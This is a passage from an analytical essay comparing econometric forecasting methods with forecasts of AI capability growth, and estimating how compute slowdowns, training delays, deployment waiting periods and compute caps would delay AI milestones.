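| VAR with three series | 1.09 | 1.46 | 1.59 |
| Bayesian VAR with seven series | 1.50 | 1.31 | 1.11 |
| **Inflation:** structural model's error | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Autoregression | 1.06 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| VAR with three series | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.37 |
| Bayesian VAR with seven series | 2.66 | 1.80 | 1.56 |
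| **Interest rate:** structural model's error | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Autoregression | 1.02 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| VAR with three series | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Bayesian VAR with seven series | 8.99 | 2.68 | 1.72 |

No method was the most accurate in every case. The autoregression was better at forecasting growth one quarter ahead and inflation at longer horizons, though only its lead on inflation was statistically significant. The rankings also changed over time. For growth at short horizons, the autoregression led in the 1990s and the structural model caught up later, but for inflation the structural model's relative accuracy declined. The Bayesian VAR, which economists had often used as the standard benchmark, was usually among the least accurate, so earlier comparisons with it had made the structural model look better than it was.

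These results come from fitting every model to the latest 20 years of data. When Gürkaynak and colleagues used all past data instead, the autoregression's error in forecasting inflation four quarters ahead went from 17% below the structural model's to 18% above it. Eight quarters ahead, it went from 12% below to 55% above. Which model forecast inflation better therefore depended on the years of data used, although Gürkaynak and colleagues describe the two sets of results as similar.

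They also warn that even a backtest using only data available at the time can include hindsight. Smets and Wouters designed their model to fit data up to about 2004, so only later forecasts fully tested it. In several cases the model did worse relative to its rivals towards the end of the period.

Structural and reduced-form models often use different data, which makes it hard to tell whether theory improved the forecasts. Wolters (2013), in *Evaluating point and density forecasts of DSGE models*, therefore paired four structural models with Bayesian VARs that used the same series, over 123 forecast dates from 1984 to 2000. At four quarters ahead, the Smets–Wouters model's inflation error was 1.25 times that of the Fed staff, compared with 1.57 for its matching VAR. A larger structural model with eleven series did worse than its VAR, at 1.43 compared with 1.38. Wolters concluded that economic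 structure did not systematically help or hurt accuracy.

Better information about the present made a clearer difference. When Wolters started the models from the Fed staff's estimate of the current quarter, the Smets–Wouters model's inflation error for the next quarter fell from 1.42 to 1.12 times the staff's error. Output growth forecasts changed little, because output growth depends less on its recent past. Wolters also found that the structural models overstated their uncertainty, possibly because the estimation treats any misfit between a model's restrictions and the data as large random shocks.

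### One month at a time or straight to the horizon

The choice between iterating a one-month model and forecasting the target date directly is separate from the choice between structural and statistical models. Both methods can be purely statistical, so comparing them tests the effect of the number of steps without testing economic theory.

Marcellino and colleagues made the largest such comparison, on 170 monthly US series from 1959 to 2002. The first four rows below give the direct method's mean squared error divided by the iterated method's, averaged across series.

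| Months ahead | 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All series, using 4 past months | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| All series, using 12 past months | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Prices, wages and money, 4 past months | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Prices, wages and money, 12 past months | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| Share of series on which an iterated version was best | 70% | 75% | 79% | 81% |

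Iterated forecasts were usually more accurate than direct ones, especially at long horizons, though the average differences were small. A 5% increase in squared error is only about a 2.5% increase in the typical error. But on a tenth of the series, the direct method's squared error was at least 23% higher when forecasting 24 months ahead from four past months of data.

Direct forecasts of prices, wages and money were clearly more accurate than iterated ones when the models used only the past four months of data. These series depend on a longer history, so the one-month-ahead model was wrong, and iterating it compounded the error. Using twelve months of data removed nearly all of the direct method's advantage. When a forecast built from a chain of steps does badly, fixing the faulty step may therefore work better than abandoning the chain.

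Pesaran and colleagues used the same series, along with simulations, to find out when direct forecasts do better. With ten years of data, the direct autoregression's squared error at 24 months was 21% higher than the iterated one's. With twenty years it was only 9% higher, and at three and six months the two were level. The researchers also tested models that added factors summarising many series, much as a capability factor summarises many benchmarks. With twenty years of data, the direct version of these models was slightly better at horizons up to a year.

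In the simulations, direct forecasts were more accurate than iterated ones only when the one-month model was badly wrong. One simulated series depended on a factor that depended on a second, which depended on a third. The third factor had no direct effect on next month's value, so a forecaster choosing variables for a one-month model could easily drop it, although it mattered several months later. In the real data, iterated factor models for prices, wages and money performed worst. When they used twenty years of data to forecast 24 months ahead, their squared bias alone was larger than the simple benchmark's total squared error.

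These results don't show that a compute chain should beat a one-step fit. An iterated forecast reuses a single equation estimated from every month of data, whereas a chain from compute to loss to accuracy needs a different equation, with its own data, for each link.

### Forecasts that assume a path

Central banks often want a forecast of inflation that assumes interest rates will follow a certain path. McCracken and McGillicuddy (2017), in *An Empirical Investigation of Direct and Iterated Multistep Conditional Forecasts*, extended the comparison of direct and iterated methods to such conditional forecasts. For each of 2,000 randomly chosen pairs of series, they gave both methods the actual path of one series.

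Iterated forecasts were again slightly better over the years that Marcellino and colleagues had studied, but the gains were large enough to matter only at long horizons. When the test included 2003 to 2016, or used only data from the calm period that began in the mid-1980s, direct forecasts were clearly better for prices, wages and money. Neither method had a clear advantage for the other series. Surprisingly, McCracken and McGillicuddy found less evidence that the VARs were misspecified during the calm period, so misspecification doesn't easily explain the direct method's gains.

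They use a simple example to show how an iterated conditional forecast can go wrong even when it knows the path. With $x$ for the interest rate and $y$ for inflation, both measured from their averages, the VAR forecast is

$$\hat{y}_{t+1} = b\,x_t + \rho\,(x_{t+1} - c\,x_t)$$

The first term is the ordinary forecast. The bracket is the surprise in the interest rate, the difference between its assumed value and the model's forecast of it, and $\rho$ converts that surprise into inflation. If the model's equation for the interest rate is wrong, the bracket includes movements that were predictable. With $b = 0.64$ and both $c$ and $\rho$ at 0.8, the correct VAR and a direct regression of inflation on the same month's interest rate both have a squared error of 0.36. If the VAR instead predicts the interest rate from its value two months earlier, its squared error rises to about 0.6, while the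 direct regression's stays at 0.36.

These tests used paths that occurred under the policies of the time, so they don't address the Lucas critique. A method could pass them and still mispredict the effect of an untried policy.

### How far the record applies to AI

None of these economists tested forecasts of AI, so their results apply to AI only by inference. A trend in scores over time closely resembles an autoregression. A compute chain resembles a structural model because it starts from causes, but a scaling law is a curve fitted to training runs and is not based on a theory of how people behave.

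Some parts of a compute model are less vulnerable to the Lucas critique than others. Developers' spending, research and choice of benchmarks to train for depend on what they expect governments to do, but the loss that a given recipe reaches with a given amount of compute does not. Suppose a law required a licence for any model with a time horizon above 100 hours. Developers might tune their models to stay just below the limit, and then neither the past relation between compute and the time horizons of released models nor the trend in those horizons by date would hold. Including compute as a variable doesn't protect a forecast from a policy that changes how developers use compute.

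Sims's objection applies to the assumption that compute affects scores only through loss, which is the same kind of restriction as the one about frost and coffee. AI researchers can test such assumptions much better than economists, who can't rerun 1992 with a different interest rate. They can train models to equal loss on different data and compare the scores, or fit a forecast to smaller models and test it on the largest. But these experiments test only what happens in training, and they can't show how much money investors will provide next year or how quickly researchers will find better methods.

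AI forecasters also have far less data than economists. Marcellino and colleagues could test most of their 170 series on more than 20 years of monthly forecasts, while Pimpale and colleagues had 38 AI models for their backtest, only a few of them at the frontier. Even with their longer records, economists found that the ranking of forecasting methods changed with the variable, the horizon and the years used for fitting, so a ranking based on a few AI models could easily reverse. In AI, the choice of fitting years has already changed the forecast time horizon for the end of 2026 about threefold. Short records also favour forecasting models with few parameters, as in the ladder experiments.

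The very low predictability of inflation in the 1990s probably doesn't carry over to AI scores, because they have been rising steeply instead of varying around an average. A steep trend creates a different problem, similar to the one with the level of the interest rate. Suppose a capability index rises by 12, 16, 13 and 15 points in four successive years. A forecaster who predicts a rise of 14 points every year is never off by more than 2, but predicts none of the differences between years. To show that compute adds useful information, a compute model would have to predict which years will have the larger gains.

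## Forecasts of what happens if compute is restricted or slows

Forecasting what happens if compute slows requires a model that includes compute as a variable, which a trend of scores over release dates does not. The coefficient on compute must also measure the effect of changing compute, and a fit across released models can't isolate that effect while compute and release date rise together. Finally, the relation between compute and scores must still hold once compute is restricted. Developers will use compute differently when it is limited, which could change the relation, as the Lucas critique warns.

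The forecaster also has to specify why compute slows. A treaty that limits the size of training runs still lets developers buy chips for experiments and hire researchers, whereas a slump in investment reduces spending on training runs, experiments and researchers. Growth in training compute could slow by the same amount in both cases, but capabilities would probably rise faster under the treaty.

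### From compute growth to time horizons

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, derives a rule for projecting time horizons from a given path of compute. It starts from the observation that time horizons and developers' research and development (R&D) compute each grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025.

The first equation makes the time horizon $h$ a function of effective compute, with $G$ for algorithmic efficiency and $C$ for training compute:

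$$h = F(GC)$$

The second describes how algorithms improve, with $X$ for the compute that developers spend on experiments:

$$\frac{dG}{dt} \propto G^{1-\beta} X^{\lambda}$$

Dividing both sides by $G$ shows that the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to $X^{\lambda}/G^{\beta}$. More experiments raise the numerator, but past progress raises the denominator because the easier ideas have already been found. The growth rate stays constant only if the numerator and denominator grow equally fast, so efficiency ends up growing at $\lambda/\beta$ times the rate of experimental compute.

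Let $\gamma$ be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. With $g$ for logarithmic growth rates, the two equations combine into

$$g_h = \gamma\left(g_C + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_X\right)$$

If training and experiments each keep a constant share of R&D compute, the compute used for each grows at the same rate as the total, and the horizon's growth rate is that rate times $\gamma(1+\lambda/\beta)$. Since the horizon and compute both grew steadily, $\gamma$ must have been constant too. If $\gamma$ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

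Whitfill and colleagues estimate $\gamma$ at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for $\lambda/\beta$ at OpenAI. The table uses those values for a developer whose compute has been growing fourfold a year. Because the growth rates are logarithmic, halving fourfold growth gives twofold growth.

| Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly growth in experimental compute | Yearly growth in time horizon | Doubling time |
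|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 4× | 3.4× | 6.8 months |
| 2× | 4× | 2.5× | 9.1 months |
| None | 4× | 1.8× | 13.9 months |
| 2× | 2× | 1.8× | 13.6 months |
| None | None | None in the long run | |

If compute growth is unrestricted, the forecast doubling time is almost exactly METR's original seven months. Holding the largest training run at a fixed size while compute for experiments keeps growing slows forecast progress about as much as halving the growth of both.

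Suppose the growth rate of compute halves when the best model has a horizon of 10 hours. Reaching 160 hours requires four doublings of the horizon, which now take 54 months instead of 27, a delay of 27 months. After another four doublings, the total delay is 54 months. More distant milestones are therefore delayed longer, even if compute growth slows no further.

The rule describes the growth rate that algorithmic progress eventually reaches, not what happens in the first weeks. If experimental compute stopped growing, algorithms would keep improving for a while at a gradually falling rate. Whitfill and colleagues think this adjustment takes months, so the rule works better for a years-long slowdown than for a short pause.

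### The test on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5

If $\gamma$ is constant, the log of the horizon should rise linearly with the log of training compute among models that share algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the other horizons from benchmark scores. They fitted one slope to all 30 data points, with a separate intercept for each combination of family and benchmark.

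The common slope explained 90.6% of the variation that the intercepts did not explain. The lines flattened for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the larger models had less text per parameter. Replacing raw compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss raised the share explained to 94.9%.

Comparing model sizes within a family is much closer to deliberately varying compute than comparing models from different years. But the test used only two families, and some flattening remained after the adjustment. The test also covers only $\gamma$. With $\lambda/\beta$ at 0.95, nearly half of the horizon's growth comes from experiments that improve the algorithms, and comparing models with identical algorithms provides no evidence about that part.

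### Delays of four and seven years

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030 and assumed that spending would then keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate. They also assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep improving as it did from 2018 to 2025. Under these assumptions, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows.

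If compute growth slows, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. This delay is longer because the 80% horizon is shorter at any given date, so more of its growth to one month happens while compute is growing slowly. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, each further gain needs more compute than the last, and the delays grow. A one-week horizon, for example, is delayed by seven years instead of two.

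Capabilities have already advanced faster than the forecast dates implied. By November 2026 the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and METR's doubling time had fallen to 3.6 months. Under the proportional rule, shortening the doubling time from 6.8 to 3.6 months would require compute growth to rise from fourfold to almost fourteenfold a year. Part of the change came from measuring different tasks and fitting the trend to different years, and experimental compute may have grown faster than outsiders know. But METR attributed most of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI help with research, which the rule does not account for.

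### Whether more researchers can replace compute

Whitfill and colleagues treat experimental compute as the only input to algorithmic progress, so adding human or AI researchers does not speed it up in their model. They acknowledge that this assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms ever faster without more chips, and that their forecasts hold only until one begins.

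An appendix adds human labour to the equation, giving researchers 67% of the weight and compute 33%. OpenAI's staff has been growing 1.6-fold a year. If that continued while compute growth halved, horizon growth would fall by about 45% instead of 50%, so human hiring hardly changes the result. AI labour could change it much more. If effective labour grew tenfold a year in the same equation and compute growth started at fourfold, halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by only 28%.

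That equation lets labour make up for missing compute without limit, which is doubtful, because researchers have to test their ideas. Economists often use a formula that can represent such a bottleneck:

$$\text{research output} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

$X$ is experimental compute and $L$ is labour, both equal to 1 today. When $\rho$ is negative, plenty of one input can't fully make up for a shortage of the other. With $\rho = -0.2$, $L^{\rho}$ approaches zero as labour grows without limit, and output approaches $2^5$, or 32 times today's level. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a limit of about 30 for the same $\rho$. There is no good direct estimate of $\rho$ for AI research.

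A thirtyfold speed-up would still be very large, so a bottleneck of this strength doesn't rule out a long period of rapid software progress. But a cut in compute does more damage when labour is abundant. Cutting experimental compute tenfold reduces output by a factor of 3.6 at today's level of labour, and by a factor of 5.7 with a hundred times as much labour.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that progress could accelerate even with fixed hardware, because software efficiency has probably grown faster than the research effort behind it. It measures research effort by the number of human researchers, but experimental compute grew over the same years, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. Some research also has to happen in sequence, and a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* found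 that limits on parallel work could delay a singularity even after AI has automated research.

### A model in which AI speeds up its own development

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built a model that includes the feedback Whitfill and colleagues leave out. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) criticises the practice of extending METR's trend by date, because growth in compute and labour may slow and AI may accelerate research. The group's own equation for algorithms has almost the same form as the one above:

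$$\frac{dG}{dt} = G^{1-\beta}R$$

Here $R$ is research effort, which replaces experimental compute. It equals the number of experiments a developer can run multiplied by its skill at choosing and interpreting them, which the group calls research taste. The number of experiments depends on compute and on coding labour from both people and AI, combined in a formula like the one with $\rho$. As effective compute rises, AI contributes more coding labour and better taste, which raises $R$ and so increases effective compute further.

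Suppose every doubling of effective compute brings $m$ doublings of research taste. With hardware fixed, research effort then grows as $G^{m}$ and the growth rate of efficiency $G$ as $G^{m-\beta}$. If $m$ is larger than $\beta$, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. If $m$ is smaller, ideas get harder to find faster than research taste improves, and progress slows unless the developer adds compute or automates more of the coding. Forecasts of a compute freeze therefore depend heavily on the difference between $m$ and $\beta$, and nobody has measured either well.

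The group draws many sets of parameter values and runs the model once with each, which gives a range of dates. The group says that data support only some of the values and the rest are guesses.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder, an AI that could replace a company's software engineers, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Much of the change came from a shorter estimate of METR's doubling time, so errors in a trend over time can still affect forecasts from a model that includes compute and feedback.

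A larger revision followed in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's assessment to calculate that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of the group's model forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

To revise the forecast, they kept the model but used only the runs that produced a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. In those runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher, which would make human AI researchers unnecessary, was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 made the date later, because it implied that the speed-up was growing more slowly. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters now expect this milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately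 slows development, and they put the chance that AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

Discarding runs that conflict with new data is reasonable when the model's structure is right. Here the model had given the evidence very little probability, so the surviving runs come from the edges of the parameter ranges. If the model was wrong because it lacks some mechanism, discarding runs can't add that mechanism.

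### How six weeks become three days

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legal limits on the pace of AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and described steps the company was already taking. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that one step was to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

Anthropic is delaying the training run but not the rest of its R&D. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

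A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how a six-week pause in training can delay a dangerous capability by much less than six weeks. Suppose a developer's annual training compute grows fivefold each year and its algorithms become ten times as efficient, so the effective compute it adds grows fiftyfold a year. Suppose also that the capability arrives when the running total of effective compute reaches some level. If training stops for six weeks now and then returns to its planned path, the total a year from now is only about 1% lower, because nearly all of it is added after the pause. The developer makes up that loss in a day. If the capability is only six months away, the loss is 8% and the delay is about eight days.

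The calculation assumes that research continues at full speed during the pause. If the missing model would have helped the researchers, the delay is longer.

The AI Futures Project could simulate such a policy only because it had changed its model in August. The older version multiplied all the training compute used so far by the latest algorithmic efficiency, as if a new algorithm improved training that had already finished. The new version simulates the training run explicitly, so a better algorithm helps only with later computation. The difference matters most when compute is cut suddenly. In Whitfill and colleagues' formula, cutting training compute tenfold reduces the horizon to 35% of its previous value, even though the developer still has the AI model it already trained.

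### Waiting periods and caps

Amodei also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Separately from Lifland, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the effect of a waiting period with the AI Futures model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. Another proposal limits the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest a cap of 15% from January 2027 in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*.

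| Restriction | Estimate from | Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute growth slows from about 2028 | Whitfill and colleagues | One-month horizon at 50% | 4 years |
| One training run starts six weeks late | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Lifland | Full automation of AI R&D | 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
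| 60-day wait for every new model | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Lifland | Full automation of AI R&D | 2 months |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities R&D | Larsen and Dean | Intelligence explosion | 1 year |

The estimates of four years and three days are consistent because Whitfill and colleagues model slower growth in all R&D compute for years, whereas Anthropic's delay postpones one use of compute by six weeks. Under their formula, a developer that ran experiments on the idle chips would keep the same total R&D compute and see no delay in capabilities.

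The two models would still give different forecasts for the same restriction. If AI automates research in 2027, as the AI Futures forecasters expect, a compute slowdown that starts in 2028 would be too late to delay that milestone. The slowdown would come before most of the growth if research stays limited by compute and progress returns to its old pace. The difference is mainly about AI labour, and better data on past compute alone wouldn't resolve it.

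Unlike a pause in training, a waiting period before a new model is used has little effect at first, because researchers continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. But each improvement in AI help reaches them late, which further delays whatever they would have built with it, so a 60-day wait can eventually delay progress by 126 days. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo conclude that compute caps slow progress immediately while waiting periods have more effect in the long term, and they would ideally combine the two.

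A cap on the share of compute a company uses for capabilities R&D can delay AI progress by a year because it reduces experiments, training and AI research labour together, and keeps them reduced. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities R&D, so a 15% cap would cut that use by a factor of 4.3.

The effect of a cut that lasts can be worked out from the equations. Suppose a policy reduces all R&D compute by a factor of $k$ and holds it there, which reduces research effort by a factor of $r$. Let $N$ be how many times slower progress becomes than if compute had merely stopped growing. At any given capability, the restricted developer has $k$ times less hardware but needs to grow only $1/N$ as fast, so its algorithms must be $k/N$ times as efficient as they would have been. Further improvements are harder to find from there, by a factor of $(k/N)^{\beta}$.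 The slowdown is therefore

$$N = r\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^{\beta}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N = \left(r\,k^{\beta}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

If compute is cut tenfold, with $r = 3.6$ as before and $\beta = 1$, progress is six times slower. Simulations with the AI Futures model also give a median slowdown of about six times. If ideas hardly get harder to find, so that $\beta$ is near zero, progress is only 3.6 times slower. If they get harder very quickly, the slowdown approaches ten times.

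### What developers do about a limit

All these estimates assume that developers obey the restriction and otherwise carry on as before, but developers can change how they use the compute they have. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from Epoch AI, forecasts slower growth in developers' total compute because each tenfold increase in their stock adds about a year to the time needed to build more. Developers could still expand training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their compute.

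Suppose R&D compute doubles from 100 units to 200 while training's share rises from 10% to 25%. Training compute grows fivefold, from 10 to 50, and experimental compute grows by two-thirds, from 90 to 150. The formula that treats the two separately gives a 2.6-fold rise in the time horizon, compared with 1.8-fold if the shares had stayed the same. A forecaster who watched only training compute would see no slowdown and predict a 3.8- to 4.2-fold rise, depending on whether they assumed that experimental compute kept its old fourfold growth or matched training's fivefold growth. The developer can't keep shifting compute to training for long, and doing so slows later algorithmic progress.

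A limit on training runs also leaves developers free to use more compute for answering questions. Reasoning models can score higher when they work for longer, so a developer could raise its scores without a larger training run. It could also distil a strong existing model into smaller ones that stay below the limit, or put more effort into algorithms that work well at a fixed scale. Each response would change the relation between training compute and scores that the forecaster fitted before the limit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose an international agreement that would prevent some of these responses by restricting dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training.

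A cap on all capabilities R&D is harder to avoid by moving compute around, but it depends on how companies classify their work. In a longer version of the compute-cap proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) identify two weak points, which are computing outside the company and capabilities research labeled as something else. They argue that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies try hard to evade the audits. If that means 6% of a company's compute, a 15% cap could allow 21% in practice, or 1.4 times the intended amount.

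Investors may also react to a restriction, possibly before it begins. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, makes it costly to expand computing capacity quickly and links hardware and software research to growth. In such a model, the amount of compute depends partly on what people expect to earn from it. A forecaster who assumes a fixed path for compute leaves out this response.

### Chinese developers as a natural experiment

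Chinese developers are the closest thing to a real test of restricted compute, because US export controls limit their supply of advanced chips. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts US AI compute at about nine times China's. The AI Futures Project cites a gap of about seven months between the two countries' best models on Epoch AI's index.

If every developer's compute grows fourfold a year, one with a ninth of the leader's compute has as much as the leader had 19 months earlier. If algorithms depended only on each developer's own experiments, the smaller developer's models would also be about 19 months behind, but the actual gap is much smaller.

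Compute may still matter as much as the models assume, because national totals don't measure how much compute each company puts into its best model. Chinese developers also learn from American ones, and the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing US development would slow China too, because Chinese companies distil US models. The seven-month gap therefore measures how far behind a restricted developer is when it can copy an unrestricted one. Under a worldwide cap there would be no unrestricted developer to copy, so progress could slow by much more than the Chinese record suggests.

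Changes in the gap would be more informative than its size. If chip restrictions doubled the compute ratio from nine to eighteen while copying remained just as easy, the lag would grow by another six months under the proportional rule.

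## Combining the two kinds of forecast

A forecaster can combine the forecast from a compute model with the one from a trend in scores. Economists have combined forecasts since the 1960s, and a combination can be more accurate than any of its parts. The gain depends mostly on whether the parts go wrong for different reasons.

### The weights that minimise error

Bates and Granger (1969) combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, basing the weights on each set's past errors. Suppose two unbiased forecasts have errors with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $\rho$. If the weights are $w$ and $1-w$, the variance of the combined error is

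$$w^2\sigma_1^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_2^2 + 2w(1-w)\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

which is smallest when

$$w = \frac{\sigma_2^2 - \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Suppose the errors of the two forecasts have standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4. If the errors are independent, the better forecast gets a weight of 64% and the combined forecast has a standard deviation of 0.24. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the better forecast gets 77% and the combined standard deviation is 0.29, barely below the 0.3 of the better forecast alone.

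The two forecasts' errors would have a correlation of 0.5 if they shared a component with a standard deviation of 0.245 and were otherwise independent. Weights that add up to 1 leave this shared error unchanged, so combining the forecasts can reduce only the rest. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues show in *The forecast combination puzzle* that the worse forecast's best weight is positive only if the correlation is below the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, which is 0.75 here. Otherwise, including the worse forecast in an ordinary average doesn't help.

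A compute chain and a trend fitted to the same models share many errors. Both go wrong if the benchmark has an unnoticed ceiling, if developers train on similar questions, or if AI starts to speed up research. In the backtest by Pimpale and colleagues, the best forecast from release dates had an error of 0.082 and the best from compute had an error of 0.105. An equal average of the two would have had an error of 0.067 if their errors were independent, but 0.081 if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. The true correlation may well have been higher, because both forecasts used the same principal component. To gain much from combining the two, a forecaster needs inputs that the trend doesn't contain, such as chip orders or controlled training runs.

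### Why equal weights are hard to beat

In theory the best weights are never worse than equal ones, but forecasters have to estimate them from past errors. Economists have repeatedly found that a simple average does better than more sophisticated weights, which James Stock and Mark Watson named the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004. The usual explanation is that errors in the estimated weights cost more than the better weights gain. If the weight is estimated independently of the forecasts $y_1$ and $y_2$, as Claeskens and colleagues show, it adds this to the variance:

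$$\mathrm{Var}(w)\,\mathrm{Var}(y_1 - y_2)$$

In the example with independent errors, equal weights give a standard deviation of 0.25 and the best weights give 0.24, so finding the best weights helps little. A forecaster who estimates them by regression needs about a dozen past pairs of forecasts just to do as well as with equal weights. AI forecasters rarely have that many, and the backtest had only three test periods.

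*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) cites similar theoretical work by Graham Elliott, who found that the largest possible gain over equal weights is often so small that errors in estimating the weights cancel it. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) adds that two combinations of the same forecasts differ meaningfully in accuracy only if their weights are very different.

Estimated weights sometimes forecast better than equal weights. Winkler and Makridakis (1983), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, tested five ways of estimating weights, and two of them beat the simple average. According to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), the runner-up in a competition to forecast 100,000 series used a method that learned how to weight nine models from the characteristics of each series. The large number of series made it possible to learn which models suit which kind of data.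 The review also reports that estimated weights tend to work better when the correlations between forecast errors are left out, because those are hard to estimate.

Equal weights can also reduce accuracy when one forecast is much worse than the other. If the errors are independent, an equal average beats the better forecast only when the worse one's typical error is less than 1.7 times as large. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 1.3 times. In the backtest, the route from compute through Elo had 2.4 times the error of the best route, so giving it equal weight would probably have made the forecast worse.

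When two forecasts are equally accurate, averaging them cuts the typical error by 29% if their errors are independent, 13% if they correlate at 0.5 and 5% if they correlate at 0.8. Clemen (1989) notes in *Combining forecasts* that the Blue Chip consensus, an average of economic forecasts, was generally considered among the most accurate forecasts of the US economy. Gürkaynak and colleagues also say that combinations often perform well, but they cite a study in which another method forecast inflation better than an equal average.

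### Using theory as a starting point for the statistics

Averaging combines two finished forecasts. Del Negro and Schorfheide (2003), in *Priors from General Equilibrium Models for VARs*, instead use a structural model to help estimate a statistical one. Their method, called DSGE-VAR, works as if the forecaster had followed these steps:

1. Use the structural model to generate artificial data.
2. Add the artificial data to the real data, with $\lambda$ artificial observations for every real one.
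3. Fit a vector autoregression to the combined data and forecast from it.

At $\lambda = 0$ the theory has no influence, and as $\lambda$ grows the forecast approaches that of the structural model. Del Negro and Schorfheide calculate the average properties of the artificial data directly, so the result doesn't depend on one random simulation. Before each forecast, they choose the $\lambda$ that makes the observed data most probable.

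They tested the method on US output growth, inflation and interest rates at 90 dates from 1975 to 1997. The best $\lambda$ was usually about 0.6, which means adding 48 artificial quarters of data to 80 real ones. The table shows how much lower the hybrid's typical error was than the errors of two vector autoregressions, one with no prior and one with a purely statistical prior that assumes each series follows its own simple path.

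| Quarters ahead | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth, compared with no prior | 17% | 15% | 12% | 19% |
| Output growth, compared with statistical prior | 1% | 6% | 4% | 22% |
| Inflation, compared with no prior | 8% | 9% | 11% | 13% |
| Inflation, compared with statistical prior | 2% | 5% | 8% | 10% |
| Interest rate, compared with no prior | 7% | 5% | 8% | 6% |
| Interest rate, compared with statistical prior | −8% | −2% | 0% | 2% |

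Much of the short-term gain came from having any sensible prior, since a purely statistical prior did nearly as well one quarter ahead. Economic theory helped more at long horizons. Overall accuracy rose and then fell as $\lambda$ increased, and the best $\lambda$ was larger for long-range forecasts. Del Negro and Schorfheide warn that these results are specific to their model and data.

A forecaster could generate artificial models from a compute chain and add them to the record of real ones, giving the artificial set a weight of $\lambda$ relative to the real set. Suppose the real scores imply that a capability index rises by 18 points for every tenfold increase in compute, but the chain implies 12. If both sets cover the same range of compute, $\lambda = 0.6$ gives a slope of $(18 + 0.6 \times 12)/1.6$, or about 16. The artificial models would steady the estimate when there are few real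 ones, and the forecaster could choose a smaller $\lambda$ to rely more on the data when there are many.

The chosen $\lambda$ also tests the theory. *On the Fit and Forecasting Performance of New-Keynesian Models* (Del Negro, Schorfheide and colleagues, 2004) uses the same method to measure how a larger structural model's fit changes as its restrictions are relaxed. If an AI forecaster's data strongly favored a $\lambda$ near zero, a link in the compute chain would probably be wrong.

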